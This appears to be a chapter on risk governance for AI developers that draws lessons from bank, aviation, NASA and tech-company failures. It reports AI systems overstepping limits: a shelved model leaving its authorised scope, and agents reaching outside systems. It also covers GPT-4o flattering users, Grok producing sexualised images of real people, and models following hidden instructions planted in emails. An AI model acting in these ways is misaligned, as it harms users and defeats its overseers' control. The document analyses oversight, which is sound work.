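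### What happens when the officer objects

Authority also comes in several strengths.

| Form of authority | Effect of an objection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The head of product may launch anyway | Nobody has to answer the objection |
| Required signature | The launch waits until the officer signs | A superior can press her to sign or give the task to someone else |
| Veto | The launch stops until she or the board lifts the objection | She may block useful products, or hesitate to use so drastic a power |
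| Recorded override | A named executive may launch after writing down the reasons | The record changes little if nobody reads it |

The difference between advice and a required signature matters most when the officer runs out of time. If she has reviewed only half the tests by launch day, the model still goes out when her role is advisory, but the launch is delayed when it requires her signature.

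A risk officer's written power may differ from the power she has in practice. If nobody has used a veto in five years, every release may have been safe, or officers may have learned not to try. A log of objections and the company's response to each would help the board tell the difference.

### A study of 72 American banks

Banking offers some statistical evidence on whether a strong risk function makes a difference. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, scored the risk functions of American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Their index combines six facts, most of which they collected by hand from public filings:

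- whether the company has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether he or she is among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee meets more often than average.

They combined the six measures using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single score that best captures how the measures vary together, so they did not have to choose the weights themselves. The sample covered 72 listed companies, which held 78 per cent of American banking assets at the end of 2007. By 2008 all of them had a chief risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished a strong risk function from a weak one. Even in 2009, that officer was among the five highest-paid executives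 at fewer than half of the companies.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank's average score for 2005 and 2006 with its results in the financial crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Banks with higher scores had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better share returns. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days. In the August 2012 manuscript, Ellul and Yerramilli estimate that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11 per cent lower tail risk during the crisis.

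The association also held over the whole period 1995 to 2010, though its size depended on the method. A score one standard deviation higher went with tail risk 5.4 per cent lower in the simplest version of the test and 13.2 per cent lower in another. The average company's shares fell 4.7 per cent on a bad day, so with these reductions they would fall about 4.4 or 4.1 per cent.

Ellul and Yerramilli found no statistically significant association between companies' scores and their holdings of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis after allowing for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks. Without that adjustment, companies with higher scores appeared to hold fewer of these securities.

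The study also doesn't establish that strong risk functions caused the better results. A cautious bank may promote its risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, in which case the promotion itself might have had no effect. Conversely, a bank may strengthen its risk function because it plans to take more risk.

Ellul and Yerramilli used the 1998 Russian financial crisis to examine whether banks learn from losses. The banks that suffered most did not strengthen their risk functions most afterwards, which suggests that a bank's culture is hard to change and may shape both its risks and its controls.

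The association remained when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. But a bank that became more cautious in a particular year could have cut its risks and promoted its risk officer at the same time. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that such changes could not explain the whole association, though they said the two explanations were very hard to separate.

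The study is indirect evidence about AI developers. Its index measures an officer's status and the board's attention, not whether the officer ever stopped anything. The harms also differ, because a fall in a bank's share price hurts the bank's shareholders, while a developer's model could harm strangers even if the developer protected its shareholders well.

### Silicon Valley Bank's missing risk officer

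Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put customers' deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement".

On paper, Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer had considerable independence. According to Fortune (2023), the officer reported directly to a risk committee of the leading directors and the chief executive, and that committee was responsible for hiring, evaluating and dismissing the officer. But Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April 2022 and left in October, and her successor, Kim Olson, took over only in December. Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023) cites the bank's proxy statement for these dates, while Fortune dates Olson's appointment to January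 2023.

Silicon Valley Bank may have had a good reason to replace its chief risk officer. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), management removed her because of concerns about her experience and qualifications. It had no permanent successor ready when it did so.

The board's risk committee more than doubled its meetings to 18 that year, Banking Dive reported. Frequent meetings raise a bank's score in Ellul and Yerramilli's index, but these did not stop executives from adding to the danger. The bank had exceeded its limit on long-term interest rate risk, and in April 2022 managers dealt with the breach by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. Longer-lasting deposits are a safer way to fund long-term securities, so the reported risk fell although the securities were the same. JPMorgan's investment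 office had got back under its own limit in much the same way ten years earlier.

Over the same period the bank removed hedges against rising interest rates. From July it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet large withdrawals, and managers responded in part by making the tests' assumptions less conservative. According to the Federal Reserve, senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and took no account of risk.

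By the end of 2022 the bank's securities had unrealised losses of about $17.7 billion, more than its capital of $15.5 billion. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and requests for another $100 billion were pending the next day.

The evidence that the vacancy caused the bank's failure is weak. The bank had exceeded its interest rate limits on and off since 2017, mostly before the vacancy. In May 2022 supervisors told it that its risk management programme was "not effective", after an examination that began in March, when Izurieta was still doing the job. The Federal Reserve's executive summary doesn't mention the vacancy among the causes of the failure. In ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), Clifford Rossi, a former risk chief at a Citigroup lending unit, said his own post had been empty for eight months before he arrived in 2007, though he thought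 such a gap could leave risks badly managed. The Federal Reserve has since hired an outside party to review the failure again, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026).

The vacancy exposes a gap that an AI developer could easily leave in its own rules. If a release needs the risk officer's signature, the rules should specify who signs when there is no risk officer. If the chief executive signs instead, the company can remove the check by being slow to fill the job.

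### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blames both Boeing and its US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

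The FAA lets employees of aircraft makers do some of its certification work. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes this practice as nearly universal in manufacturing. At Boeing, the company pays these "authorized representatives", but they act for the FAA when they judge whether a design meets the agency's rules. The Boeing executive who led this operation was also the company's vice president for safety, security and compliance.

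The arrangement is attractive because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than outsiders do. But House investigators found "inherent conflicts of interest", according to Business Jet Traveler. In several cases, authorized representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. A representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, some of which never reached the FAA and did not lead to adequate design changes.

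Boeing had a large financial reason to keep the FAA from treating MCAS as a new function. The FAA might then have required pilots to train in a simulator, which could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. According to CBS News, Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, told reporters that people at Boeing had agreed in 2013 never to talk about MCAS outside the company. The investigators also raised concerns that Boeing put undue pressure on the employees who represented the FAA.

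Boeing's representatives had the regulator's authority but depended on Boeing for their careers. The FAA's own inspectors did not work for Boeing, but the agency overruled some of their recommendations in the company's favour.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House investigators treated this as evidence against the regulations, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in under five months. The FAA replied that it welcomed the scrutiny but that its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Governments that want to rely on AI developers' own testers would face the same choice between testers who know the product and testers who are independent of its maker.

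### Bing in India and Grok's images

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review new models for major risks before public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged that in 2022 Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval (Kevin Roose, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, New York Times, 2024).

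Microsoft first denied it and said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. After the article appeared, the company withdrew the denial and said Bing had run small tests that included results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

Somebody at Microsoft was able to start the tests without the board's approval. The tests were small, but later approval could not have protected the people who had already used the model. A company can prevent this by programming its servers not to run a model for outside users until the risk officer has entered an approval. Banks use a similar lock for large payments that two employees must release.

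The safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, mentioned no central risk function, so it was unclear whether anyone there had the authority to stop a release. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's Grok model to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in underwear or bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's safety staff had announced their departures in the preceding weeks. An unnamed source told CNN that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image tool.

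The timing does not prove that the departures caused the failure, and a larger safety team without authority might have changed nothing. xAI answered journalists' questions with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". X said it removed illegal material and suspended the accounts responsible, and Musk said users who made illegal images would face the same consequences as those who uploaded them. In January the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. The company could therefore restrict the feature when it chose to, and an officer with the authority to switch it off could have done so while engineers worked on the block.

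### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters (2026) reported this, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A comparable failure for the computer-operating model would be tidying the project folder as asked, then logging in to the client's account without permission.

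Developers do not always go ahead with a launch. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of a test result, before customers had used the model.

Circumstances made the decision easier. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so it already had a new flagship to sell. It had also just paused training of its most capable models after agents reached outside systems, and another failure would have been hard to explain. The same decision would be harder for a company that had no recent embarrassing incident and was losing customers to a rival's model.

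How this case reflects on OpenAI's risk function depends on who made the final decision. If the company's Safety Advisory Group recommended a delay and the executives agreed, its advice was enough to delay the release this time, but it might not be enough when the executives disagree.

### Authority, money and consequences

Sharma argues that a pause needs explicit authority, money to sustain it and consequences for anyone who bypasses it. The rules should specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't wait until after the launch to justify it.

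Sharma's second condition is that the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, including the computing bills, the promises to customers and the effect on staff pay. He chose 90 days as a stress test, not as a standard length for a pause.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose the developer of the computer-operating model spends $10 million a day and earns $6 million a day from older products. It expects the new model to bring in another $5 million. If it launches on time, it makes $1 million a day. If it pauses, it loses $4 million a day, so a 90-day delay would use up

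90 × $4 million = $360 million.

With $200 million in the bank, the company would run out of money on day 50. Its risk officer may have an absolute veto, but everyone knows that using it for the full 90 days would close the company. The board could keep a larger reserve or negotiate computing contracts that allow postponed payments. A much cheaper option is to forbid the sales team to promise customers a release date before the risk review ends.

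Sharma wants any bypass reported promptly to the responsible board committee, followed by a corrective plan and clear penalties for unauthorised overrides. At Silicon Valley Bank, executives' pay gave them no reason to respect a risk limit. A developer could cancel the bonus of an executive who launches without the required approval. Only the board can cancel a chief executive's bonus, so the threat is weak if the directors usually defer to the chief executive. Sharma also suggests that companies buying AI should negotiate for notice when a developer weakens the protections it promised, and for the right to end the contract where feasible. Customers could then penalise the developer even if the board did not.

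Sharma argues from incentives, not from data on companies that have tried this, but his conditions match the cases above fairly well. Microsoft's testers could start before the safety board gave its approval, and Boeing's representatives worked for a company that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars if they drew attention to MCAS.

### Who answers for a blocked release

A veto gives part of the release decision to a risk officer who is not accountable for the product. If she approves a model that causes harm, people will ask why, but few people will notice if she blocks a safe model that hospitals might have used to find security flaws. She therefore has a reason to refuse too often. Her approval can also give the head of product the false sense of security that critics of the three lines model fear. Once she has approved a model, it is harder for her to admit later that it was dangerous.

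These are good reasons not to let the risk officer decide alone, but a company can give her a narrower power to refuse a launch only on grounds it has fixed in advance, such as a model following more than 2 per cent of hidden instructions in a test. The head of product would still have to request the launch and sign a statement that he accepts the remaining risk. Because the launch would need approval from both, he could not pass the responsibility to her.

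The chief executive could keep the power to override a decision to stop a release, if the override is in writing and the board learns of it early enough to intervene. This returns the final decision to someone accountable for the product. It also brings back the danger that overrides will make the power to stop a release ineffective, much as JPMorgan's temporary increase in its risk limit kept that limit from restraining anyone.

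A chief executive's freedom to override an objection to a release should depend on whether the company can undo the release. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the board can read the chief executive's reasons and have the model withdrawn if it disagrees, although some harm may already have occurred. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, which it can't recall, the chief executive should need the board's consent before overriding the objection.

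## Whether warnings reach the people who decide

A board can refuse an override only if the directors learn what the risk officer was worried about. That worry usually starts with an engineer several levels below them, and each manager in between decides what to pass on. Suppose there are four such managers and each passes on 80 per cent of the serious concerns they hear. The share that reaches the board is

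0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41,

or about two in five, even though every manager passed on most of them. They can't simply forward everything, because the directors would then have to find the serious warnings among hundreds of minor ones.

Managers who summarise a warning tend to drop the uncertainty first. Say a tester reports that a model that operates a computer followed 7 per cent of the hidden instructions in emails. She adds that she only had time to test English and suspects the results are worse in other languages. Her manager reports the 7 per cent and says engineers are building a filter. The release committee then sees a slide with a green mark beside "hidden instructions". Each version is defensible, but the committee never learns that nobody tested other languages.

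A warning can also have little effect even when it is passed on in full. Staff stop reacting to a limit that the company exceeds every week without harm. Managers may ask the person who objects to a launch to prove that it is dangerous, when the people who want to launch should have to show that it is safe. With a new product, the data to prove danger often don't exist. Employees who expect their managers to punish or ignore them may not raise the problem at all.

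### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work.

Neither organisation had expected hot gas to touch the rings. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, a test in 1977 showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". The second shuttle flight, in 1981, came back with a partly burned ring, but the managers at the highest-level review of the next flight did not hear about it.

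As more of the space shuttle's O-rings came back damaged, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In March 1984, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center justified the next flight by citing a calculation that gas could burn away at most 2.3 millimetres of a ring and a laboratory test in which a ring missing 2.4 millimetres still sealed. Engineers later lowered the predicted maximum to 1.8 millimetres, but one ring lost 4.3 millimetres on a flight in April 1985.

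The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as departures from a norm, such as a safety rule, becoming ingrained in an organisation. NASA judged each flight against what it had accepted on earlier ones, so the standard shifted without anyone deciding to change it. An AI developer could loosen its 2 per cent limit on hidden instructions in the same way. If it accepts each new model that is no more than a fifth worse than the last, the rate could reach about 5 per cent after five models (2 × 1.2⁵). Showing the original limit beside every new result would make the drift visible.

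Summaries of the seal problem became shorter as the danger grew. After the coldest flight so far, in January 1985, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis that identified low temperature as a concern. NASA's most senior review received this as a one-page chart that described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. That summer, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it six times in a row. The senior managers responsible for launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

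On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about −3°C. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 12°C. According to testimony gathered by the Rogers Commission, the engineers told Marshall by teleconference that evening that NASA should not launch below 12°C. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight.

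Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, could not quantify the danger when Marshall asked him to. Somebody pointed out that a flight in warm weather had also damaged its seals. The managers were comparing only the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four flights with seals at 17°C or below, but only three incidents in the twenty flights at 19°C or above.

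Thiokol then left the call for what was supposed to be five minutes. Allan McDonald, its representative at the launch site, testified that NASA had asked for a reassessment, while Mulloy said Thiokol had asked for the break. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers.

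Thiokol recommended launching half an hour after leaving the call. Lund later told the commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready, and he said he had not noticed the change.

Marshall's managers had not heard the discussion inside Thiokol. When one of them asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke. Around 11:30 that night, Mulloy talked to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the seals. Mulloy testified that the seals were a matter for his level of management, which had resolved it, and that no launch rule had been violated. The launch director, Gene Thomas, said afterwards that he would not have launched if he had known.

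The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer, and many news stories took its report to mean that managers had broken the rules. After years of research, Vaughan disagreed. According to Times Higher Education, she found that the supposed violations were consistent with NASA's rules, and that engineers and managers had together come to see the damage as normal. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* therefore treats the launch as a mistake rather than misconduct.

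Her explanation fits the years before the launch better than the last night, when the engineers objected and their managers overruled them. If she is right, prevention is also harder, because dismissing people who break the rules won't help if the rules let a project manager waive a safety constraint without telling anyone above him.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when one client, the investment firm Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. After more than 80 interviews, the firm found no fraud by the bank's staff. It found that the bank's systems had identified the danger and that staff at several levels had failed to act on it (Credit Suisse, *Report on Archegos Capital Management*, 2021).

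Archegos used swaps, contracts that let it profit from rising share prices without buying the shares. If prices fell, Archegos owed the bank money, so it had to leave a deposit, called margin. In 2019 the bank cut this deposit from an average of 20 per cent of a position's value to 7.5 per cent. The deposit also stayed the same when the position rose in value, so a deposit of $7.5 million on $100 million of shares would be only 3.75 per cent of their value if the share price doubled.

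The bank's limit on its potential loss from Archegos in a severe market crash was $250 million, but by late July 2020 the estimated loss was $828 million. The business side argued for a milder test called "Bad Week", and the risk staff agreed. JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank had also changed a measurement when it showed too much risk. Even under the milder test, the estimated loss from Archegos was nearly twice the limit. Archegos also exceeded another limit, of $20 million, more than 25 times over, but staff paid little attention because they distrusted a recent change in how the bank calculated it.

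The analyst responsible for Archegos in the bank's independent credit risk team told his supervisor that the business's own risk unit was short of staff and had lost everyone he trusted to stand up to a client. A former salesman who had looked after Archegos for years now ran that unit. The supervisor agreed, and they raised this with the unit, which told them it was making progress.

After losing $214 million on another client, Credit Suisse had just created a committee for cases like this. The committee discussed Archegos in September 2020, set no deadline, and did not discuss it again for almost six months. When the committee met again on 8 March 2021, the bank had $20 billion of swap positions with Archegos, four times as much as with the next largest client. The committee told the head of the risk unit to move Archegos to a stricter deposit scheme within a couple of weeks or, failing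 that, to request another $250 million, although the scheme the bank had already proposed would have required about $1.3 billion.

Archegos put off the bank's calls, and the bank never collected the $250 million. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid $2.4 billion of surplus deposits back to Archegos. The contract entitled Archegos to ask for that money, but it also let the bank demand a larger deposit on three days' notice. Staff were afraid of losing the client. The bank's loss was more than 300 times the $17.4 million of revenue that Archegos had brought in during 2020.

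Archegos appeared 45 times in the papers of four risk committees in 2020 and 2021, usually on crowded slides with figures four to six weeks old. The minutes record that the committees discussed it at eight of the meetings where it appeared. Archegos appeared once in the board's papers, on page 47 of an appendix. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos on 24 March 2021, two days before the default.

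The special committee's rules let it take a matter to more senior executives only when its members could not agree. The members agreed on a weak plan, so the warning did not reach those executives. A better rule would require any large breach to be reported to them after a fixed number of days, even if the committee was satisfied with its plan.

The report may leave out some of what senior people could have known. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* (Risk.net) points out that American rules required the board or chief executive of the unit trading the swaps to review quarterly risk reports, and that the investigators did not discuss this duty. The board also commissioned the investigation, which found that nobody had warned the board.

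### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update caused the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why it decided to launch the update.

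One cause was probably a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

Before the launch, the automated tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which nobody specifically reported. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

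The company considered holding back the update because the testers were uneasy about it, but launched it because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers.

The A/B test was especially poor evidence here because it partly measured whether people liked the model. People often like flattery, so a model with this fault could score better than one without it. But OpenAI doesn't say in its account how many earlier updates also felt slightly off to testers and turned out to be harmless. If there were many, ignoring the testers was a more reasonable mistake than it looks in hindsight.

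OpenAI announced that faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could now block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. Previously, it had mostly used its tests for deception and made-up facts to track progress, and the results did not directly block a launch. It also promised to add tests for flattery, let some volunteers try certain models early, and publish the known limitations of each update. The account leaves out who made the decision in April and who would decide next time whether a tester's unease was serious enough to block a launch.

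### Absent, unheard or outweighed

Thiokol's managers heard the warning but gave it less weight than a customer's displeasure. The warning never reached NASA's launch director. He would have received it under a rule requiring the contractor's recommendation to include any engineer's dissent, in the engineer's own words.

Credit Suisse's committee had the essential figures but treated them as something to negotiate with the client. Better slides might have helped the board, but the committee needed a rule that took effect automatically, such as a ban on new trades with any client who stayed over a limit for a month.

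OpenAI's decision-makers knew that the testers were uneasy but gave more weight to favourable data. Nobody had tested for flattery, so there was no specific warning about it. Passing the testers' comments to more senior staff would probably have changed little, since they would have seen the same favourable results. Someone needed to ask whether a model that flattered users would also have produced those results.

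### Channels that go round the hierarchy

Companies can give employees a way to raise a warning when their manager won't pass it on. Anonymous reporting hides who raised the problem, while protected disclosure lets employees give their names under a promise, sometimes backed by law, that nobody will retaliate against them. Direct access lets a particular person, such as the chief risk officer, speak to a director without asking the chief executive first.

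Anonymity would have done little for Boisjoly, the Credit Suisse analyst or OpenAI's testers, who had already told colleagues or superiors what they thought. It matters more to someone who has stayed silent out of fear, but it may not protect them in a small team. If only three people tested the computer-operating model in other languages, their manager can easily guess who reported the results.

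Direct access could have helped at NASA, because Thomas had the authority to stop the launch and testified that he would have used it. But Boisjoly might not have called him, because he told the Rogers Commission that management had the right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice and that he saw no point in doing more. A company can work around this reluctance by requiring the person who approves a release to ask the testers directly, without their manager present, whether they would release it.

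Anthropic lets employees report broken rules to a board member when the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but such a channel can miss a danger that breaks no rule. Mulloy believed that launching with cold seals violated no launch rule, and OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that something was off. The anonymous channel that California requires of large developers also covers serious dangers.

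Warnings also have to arrive quickly. California's law requires developers to share these reports with directors at least quarterly, but Thiokol's engineers had less than a day between learning the forecast and the launch. An AI developer's reporting channel therefore needs to include someone who can delay a release the same evening, while a slower investigation establishes who was right.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether employees trust a reporting channel, because a year without reports could mean that employees had no concerns or that they didn't trust the channel enough to raise them. A developer could publish how many reports it received, how long it took to answer them and how often a report changed a release. It could also check whether anyone had first internally reported the problems that came to light some other way.

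Taking a warning outside the company can work when raising it internally fails, though often too late to prevent the harm. Microsoft corrected its account of the Bing tests in India only after a former OpenAI researcher spoke to the New York Times, about two years after the tests.

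## Compliance that exists on paper

A company can appoint a risk officer, open an anonymous reporting channel and train all its staff, and then make the same decisions it would have made anyway. This is symbolic compliance, in which offices, policies and training give outsiders the impression of control without changing what the company does. It can happen without anyone lying, since the compliance staff and the executives who fund the programme may all work hard and believe in it.

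### How a programme loses touch with decisions

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, gives the classic account of compliance that exists only on paper, which they called decoupling. Organisations depend on the approval of regulators, investors and customers, and they win it partly by adopting structures that those groups regard as proper. When a structure gets in the way of daily work, managers keep it to protect the organisation's reputation, but let the work carry on separately because complying would take time and money. Decoupling lasts because people avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and trust that everyone else is doing their job properly.

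The developer of the computer-operating model might create a risk review because regulators expect one. If the early reviews delayed two launches, product managers might start sending their paperwork to the risk team the evening before a release, after the company had given customers a date. The reviewers would find little and sign off. At the end of the year, the company could truthfully report that it had reviewed all 40 releases.

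Lauren Edelman studied how the law can encourage this. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work without spelling out how employers had to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices and written rules, which showed respect for the law but left managers much of their old freedom to hire and promote. In later research, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had helped to define what the law required of them. California's phrase "internal governance practices" leaves AI developers similar room to decide how to comply. If most of them appoint risk officers who can only advise, courts may come to treat that as normal.

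Auditors may not notice the gap. As Power explained in his earlier book *The Audit Society* (1997), auditors can't redo all of an organisation's work, so they check its system of control instead, and the organisation learns to produce records that are easy to check. An auditor at the invented developer could confirm all 40 signatures without learning that the reviewers had one evening for each.

Such offices are not always for show. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared the diversity measures taken by 708 American workplaces with who later became a manager. Making particular staff or a committee responsible for the result had considerably more effect than training, which had little.

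### Counting courses

Hui Chen, who used to advise American fraud prosecutors on corporate compliance, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School argued in *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018) that companies spend heavily on compliance but tend to measure activity instead of results. For example, they track the share of employees who completed a course, when they should measure whether the course changed anyone's behaviour. Completion is easy to count, and a company can push it close to 100 per cent by sending reminders.

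Suppose 98 per cent of the developer's engineers have finished a course on its release rules. The compliance team then sends 50 of them a realistic request to give a customer early access to a model that nobody has approved, and 20 of them grant it. The completion figure is correct, but the board could not tell from it that two engineers in five would break the rule under mild pressure. The test result is also more useful, because the team can change the course, or lock the servers so that no engineer can grant access alone, and then repeat the test.

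### Facebook's privacy orders

In 2012, Facebook agreed to an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that required a privacy programme and an outside assessment of it every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the two years to February 2017 and found the privacy controls effective. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about Facebook users through a personality quiz.

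In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty for Facebook's breaches of the 2012 order and a much more demanding order to replace it. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and write down its decisions. An independent committee of the board would oversee privacy, and only that committee could dismiss the compliance officers. Mark Zuckerberg and those officers had to certify compliance every quarter and faced personal civil and criminal liability for false statements. The outside assessor had to gather its own evidence rather than rely mainly on what managers told it.

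Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that Facebook could still decide for itself how much data to collect, provided it left a paper trail. The penalty was less than a month of the company's revenue, which was about $71 billion in 2019.

In May 2023 the FTC accused Facebook, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the new order. It cited the outside assessor, who had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Meta called the move a political stunt. The accusation suggests that the company still lacked a fully working programme, but also that the new assessment was more useful than the old one, since this assessor reported problems.

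In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The documents showed that Meta was also considering this for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complicated ones, and that it audited the automated results. It also said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme. In October it laid off some of its risk review staff.

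Meta's defence has some merit. A reviewer with 30 files to approve by Friday may be no more careful than software, and software applies the same rule to the last file as to the first. The weak point is the questionnaire. A team that doesn't realise its new feature reveals where teenagers live will answer "no" when asked about risks to minors, and the software will approve the project. An experienced reviewer might have asked a question that wasn't on the form. Meta could show whether this matters by having people review a random sample of automated approvals from scratch and publishing how often they disagreed with the software.

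### Twitter's security programme

Twitter accepted an FTC order in 2011, after hackers gained administrative control of the service. The company had to run a comprehensive security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years for ten years. In 2022 it paid $150 million because it had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people gave for security.

That same summer, Twitter's former head of security, Peiter Zatko, told American authorities that the company had never complied with the 2011 order. He alleged that about half of the staff had access to sensitive systems and that executives had misled the board. According to the Washington Post's account of his disclosure, one presentation reported that 92 per cent of employees' computers had security software installed, but omitted that the software had flagged about a third of those machines as insecure.

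Twitter said his account was inaccurate and lacked important context, and that it had dismissed him for poor performance. He had an obvious grievance, so his allegations need corroboration. But if he was right about the presentation, the directors saw only a measure of activity, although the same software could have shown them what effect it had.

### Staff who lose to the launch date

*Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, shows how responsible-AI staff, whose job is to make products fairer and less harmful, experience decoupling. It draws on interviews with people in Silicon Valley who "owned" ethics for their companies. These employees had to work within their colleagues' assumptions that talented engineers can be trusted to sort out ethical problems, that technical tools will fix them, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. Objections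 that led to a checklist were welcome, but it was much harder to raise one that implied giving up a profitable product.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues found three recurring obstacles for employees working on AI ethics. Companies scheduled work around product launches, so ethics came second. They rewarded teams for hitting numerical targets, but prevented harms are hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these employees relied on. Because the employees had little formal power, they often had to persuade product teams one by one, and they took a personal risk when they pressed too hard.

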